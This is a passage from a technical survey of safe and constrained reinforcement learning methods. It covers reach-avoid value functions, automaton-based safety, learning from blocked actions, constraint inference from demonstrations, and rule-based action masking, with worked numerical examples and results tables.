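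The last row shows that discounting can make an unsafe path look safe. The path breaks the constraint, but the current clearance of 3 pulls the value above zero. Raising $\gamma_c$ to 0.99 makes the value negative again, at −0.17. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of the safe set, and proposes an update that keeps the zero boundary in the right place. In its numerical tests, the boundary matched the standard solution.

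Fisac and colleagues checked the values from Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Conventional grid-based solvers can't handle nearly that many variables, because a grid with 100 points per variable already has a trillion points with six variables.

### Safe or unsafe at each stage of a task

Manganaris and colleagues built Automaton Constrained Q-learning on the worst-moment value. A user writes the task in a formal logic, for example "reach A, then B, and stay out of the red zone until you have reached A". Software translates this into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the current stage. The safety rule for each stage forbids transitions into states from which the task can no longer succeed, and the logic provides a clearance for the rule.

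The agent learns a value $W(s,a)$ with the target

$$y_W = (1-\gamma_c)\,h + \gamma_c \min\big\{h,\; W(s',a')\big\}$$

where $a'$ is the action its current policy would take next. As in Constrained DQN, the safety estimate therefore changes whenever the policy does. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q$-value among those with $W > 0$. Manganaris and colleagues describe this as classification, because only the sign of $W$ matters. A limit of zero then works for every task, whereas a limit on summed cost depends on the size of the costs. They also raise $\gamma_c$ towards 1 during training, which gradually removes the distortion from discounting.

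Averaging weakens this test when outcomes are random. If an action's worst moment has a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8 and the action passes. An accurate summed cost with a zero limit would reject it.

The recursion can even overstate the average. Suppose the clearance is 0.2 now, 1 at the next step, and then either 1 or −0.6 with equal probability. The lowest clearance is then 0.2 or −0.6, which averages −0.2. The recursion averages the two endings before comparing them with the current clearance, so with $\gamma_c = 1$ it gives 0.2, and the action passes. Manganaris and colleagues state that the fully trained agent never incurs a violation if it can avoid one, but this can fail when transitions are random.

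They tested the method on a simulated point robot, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five training runs of 5 million steps for each task. One comparison method, the logical options framework, trains a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. The other, based on reward machines, ends the episode when a violation occurs. The table gives the percentage of successful test episodes for the point robot, quadcopter and four-legged robot, in that order.

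| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-learning | Logical options | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and avoid a zone | 100 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 8.8 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
| Avoid a zone until the first goal, then reach a second | 60 / 97.5 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 / 0 |
| Loop between two goals and avoid a zone | 62.5 / 82.5 / 77.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The logical options method succeeded in 76 to 100 per cent of episodes on two tasks without a safety rule, so its failures here come mainly from the safety rule. The new method was not consistently reliable either. It averaged 60 per cent success on the second task, with a standard deviation of 54.8 over five runs, which is what three perfect runs and two complete failures would give.

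Manganaris and colleagues also replaced the worst-moment value with a discounted sum of costs. Success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent with the best of four cost limits (0, 10, 40 and 60). This drop probably exaggerates the advantage of the worst-moment value, because the positive limits allow violations, which a successful episode must not have, and the limit of zero lacked the small tolerance that a neural network needs.

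The agent also learned from failed attempts by treating the place it had reached as the goal. This mattered as much as the safety value. Without it, success across all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent. In the last test, a policy for a robot arm completed all 16 simulated runs among the shelves of a cabinet, and then worked on the real arm. The simulated cabinet had the same geometry as the real one.

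### Learning from refused commands

Some machines already have a guard that blocks unsafe actions. A motor may ignore a command that would overheat it, and a cleaning robot may turn round at an obstacle. Exploration is then safe, but an ordinary DQN learns very little from a rejected action. The agent stays where it is and receives no reward, so the target for the rejected action is $\gamma \max_b Q(s,b)$. If the best allowed action is worth 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the rejected action is worth 0.792. A network can easily fail to separate two values this close, so the agent may repeat the rejected action many times.

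Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, added a second term to DQN's training loss. It pushes the value of a refused action $a^-$ below that of every allowed action, by a gap $m$:

$$\Big(\max\big\{0,\; Q(s,a^-) - \min_{b \in \hat F(s)} Q(s,b) + m\big\}\Big)^2$$

The agent rarely visits the same state twice, so it can't look up which actions the guard allows. A separate network learns this from past refusals and supplies the estimated set $\hat F(s)$.

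Suppose the two allowed actions are worth 0.6 and 0.8, and $m$ is 0.1, the value used in the experiments. The new term pulls the refused action's value down toward 0.5, while the ordinary loss pulls it up toward 0.792. With the published weights of 0.5 and 1, it settles at about 0.69 if the other values stay fixed. That is still above the worse allowed action but well below the better one, so the greedy agent chooses the better action.

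The agent had to find the exit of a maze in which the color of each room determined which 3 of 15 actions worked. An ordinary DQN reached the exit only 20 per cent of the time, because it typically learned the actions for one room and kept trying forbidden ones in the others. The ordinary DQN also solved a text adventure with 46 commands in half the runs. The modified agent tried fewer forbidden actions in both tasks and learned near-optimal policies faster. Seurin and colleagues compared it only with ordinary DQN, so it is unclear whether a small fixed penalty for each refusal would have worked as well.

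Earlier methods removed an action once they were confident it was invalid, so a mistake could permanently exclude a useful action. The new loss only lowers an action's value, so the agent can recover from such a mistake. But the agent may also choose a forbidden action again, so the guard is still needed.

### What demonstrations leave open

In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, the agent infers an expert's reward from recordings of the expert, and the designer supplies the constraints and their limits. The method assumes the expert takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$. If a driver keeps the lane in 80 per cent of cases and moves left in 10 per cent, the two $Q$-values differ by ln 8, or about 2.1. The agent computes the immediate rewards from these differences, then learns a new reward Q-function with the restricted target of Constrained DQN.

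In a simulated motorway test, the expert had learned to drive without a keep-right rule. The new agent imitated the expert but had to move right whenever there was a gap of at least 20 seconds. It drove almost as fast as the expert and, as expected, never broke the rule, because it could check the rule directly and choose only among allowed actions. The more informative result is that it learned to drive well from 1,000 recorded steps, or about half an hour of driving.

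Inferring the constraints is harder because an action the expert never takes may be forbidden, or the expert may have had no reason to take it. As *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume the rewards are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) forbids behavior that the rewards make likely but that no demonstration contains.

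Even when the expert's rewards are known, demonstrations help identify bans only on actions the expert would otherwise be likely to take. Consider an expert who chooses between two routes with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their rewards. If both routes are allowed and their rewards are equal, the chance of never seeing the second route in ten demonstrations is 1 in 1,024, so its absence is strong evidence of a ban. If the second route's reward is 5 lower, the expert would take it only 0.7 per cent of the time even if it were allowed. The chance of not seeing it in ten demonstrations is then 94 per cent, so its absence is almost no evidence either way. An agent that later has a reason to take this route cannot tell from the demonstrations whether it is allowed.

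A constraint can also prevent an observer from inferring the reward. In an example from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert chooses between two actions and may take the first at most 75 per cent of the time. The first action is worth 2 more than the second, and without the constraint the expert would take it 88 per cent of the time. With the constraint, the expert takes it 75 per cent of the time, as it would for any advantage above ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell an advantage of 2 from one of 200.

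### Safety as likeness to the expert

SafeQIL avoids inferring constraints at all. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, give the agent the task reward and a set of safe demonstrations, but no costs. A classifier learns to estimate the probability $p(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent's effective reward is

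$$p(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-p(s)\big)\ln p(s)$$

In a state that looks exactly like the demonstrations, this is the ordinary reward. At $p = 0.05$, it is almost entirely a penalty of about 2.8. The agent also caps its $Q$-values in unfamiliar states, using the most similar demonstrated state to set the cap, which limits the influence of large rewards far from the demonstrations. The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, and so the least similar one, but the text makes clear that the most similar state is intended.

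The tests used four simulated tasks for a small robot or car. People recorded 40 demonstrations per task with a keyboard. The table gives average reward followed by average cost. Soft actor-critic, the underlying algorithm, ignores safety.

| Task | Soft actor-critic | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5, 49.2 | 5.3, 34.2 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8, 392.2 | 27.1, 29.3 | 24.3, 0 |
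| Press buttons | 19.5, 299.3 | −3.8, 70.1 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5, 245.4 | −0.6, 57.2 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92 per cent, but none of its agents was safe. In three of the tasks, the human demonstrators earned more reward than the SafeQIL agent. A rival method that infers explicit constraints had lower costs than SafeQIL in three tasks, but its reward was far lower in two of them.

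The cap on $Q$-values did not clearly improve safety. In the first task, removing it lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0, but the results varied more across the three training runs.

Similarity to expert demonstrations is also an imperfect measure of safety. A method that relies on it will treat a safe area as dangerous if no expert visited it, and may treat a state just inside an obstacle as safe because it is very similar to the demonstrated path beside it.

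### Feasible sets from written rules

An agent doesn't have to learn the feasible set if an engineer can write a test for whether an action is permitted in a given state. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test with an agent that learns from both stored data and live experience. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, the guardian replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The update target uses only permitted actions.

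The rule never changes, so an exact version of the method converges for the same reason as Constrained DQN with single-step constraints, as long as every state has a permitted action. The proof doesn't cover the actual agent, which uses neural networks and a weighted average instead of the maximum.

The agent stores the action that the guardian carried out, not the one it proposed, so it never learns that proposing a forbidden action leads to a disappointing outcome. Its policy update also considers all actions, including forbidden ones whose estimated values have never been checked against outcomes. The agent may therefore keep proposing forbidden actions, so the guardian must stay on after training.

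On 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of live play each, the agent averaged 3.02 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, 45 per cent above earlier methods that combine stored and live data. The score measures reward, not safety, and the agent also used new schedules for sampling its data. "Nearest" has no obvious meaning for joystick moves, because the distance between two moves depends on how the programmer encodes them.

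In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) supply the rules and let the agent learn to read the state. In a Sudoku puzzle made of handwritten digits, for example, "never repeat a number in a row" is easy to write down, but the agent sees only pixels and must learn which digits they show. After each move, it finds out whether it broke a rule, but not what the digits were. A network assigns probabilities to the possible readings of the board, with zero for any reading that contradicts the rules. Adding the probabilities of the readings that permit a move gives the probability that the move is allowed, and the network learns by comparing this with whether the move broke a rule.

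The agent then masks every move that its most likely reading forbids. Han and colleagues trained it with PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, on 16 puzzles: ordinary and handwritten Sudoku, placing queens on a chessboard, and coloring graphs. By the end of training, it broke a rule in 0.1 to 6.1 per cent of episodes, the lowest rate on every puzzle. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, broke one in 36 to 100 per cent of episodes.

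The rules help the new agent generalize from a single illegal move. In one test, it learned from one such move to avoid three related ones as well, while an agent with a Lagrange multiplier avoided only the original move. When Han and colleagues replaced the rule-based reader with an ordinary network, training became very unstable.

The method still breaks rules early in training, while the network is learning to recognise digits. Its mask also ignores the network's uncertainty, so if the network gives a digit a 55 per cent chance of being a 1 and a 45 per cent chance of being a 7, the agent may place another 7 in the same row. The rules must be correct, and preparing them for the network can take time that grows exponentially with their number, although this is done only once.

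### When checking an action is expensive

In some applications the rule is clear but applying it takes a lot of work. An engineer who changes a building's design may need extensive simulations to check that it still meets the requirements, so checking every possible change in advance would be impractical. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies how an agent should choose which actions to check.

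They assume that every action has a list of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$ and that its validity depends on a linear score:

$$a \text{ is valid in } s \iff \phi(s,a)^\top u > 0$$

The agent doesn't know the weights $u$, but each attempt reveals the exact score. An invalid attempt ends the episode. Suppose the agent learns that an action with features (1, 0) scores 0.5 and one with features (0, 1) scores −0.3. It can then compute, without trying either action, that (1, 1) scores 0.2 and is valid, while (1, 2) scores −0.1 and is invalid. At any time, the agent can sort actions into those certified as valid, those certified as invalid, and those not yet certified either way.

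Since $d$ independent scores determine all the weights, an agent that never repeats a known mistake makes at most $d$ invalid attempts. An optimistic agent acts on the most favorable rule that fits its observations. If each episode has $H$ steps and each step earns at most 1, this agent therefore loses at most $dH$ in total reward. In the worst case, any method loses at least $(d-1)H/4$ over a long enough run. With $d = 16$ features and $H = 10$ steps, these bounds are 160 and 37.5.

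An optimistic agent can still waste reward, because it immediately tries any action that might earn slightly more than a safe alternative, and may lose the whole episode. Reboul and colleagues propose an agent that plans its tests, so it can collect reward with certified actions first and test an uncertain one near the end. In an episode of 100 steps that each earn 1, a failed test loses 100 in reward at the first step but only 1 at the last. The planning agent assigns a bonus to reaching an uncertified action, set just high enough for exploration to match the most optimistic forecast.

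On 1,000 small random problems, the two agents performed about equally well when they started with no knowledge of the rule. When they started with the rule from a similar earlier task, both did much better, and the planning agent outperformed the other in all but the smallest problems. Its advantage shrank as the tasks became less similar, because it then had fewer certified actions to use while exploring.

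These results depend on exact scores. A building simulation might report how far a design falls short of a requirement, but a refused command usually comes with no such measurement. The analysis also treats an invalid attempt as lost reward, which is reasonable for a rejected drawing but not for a collision.
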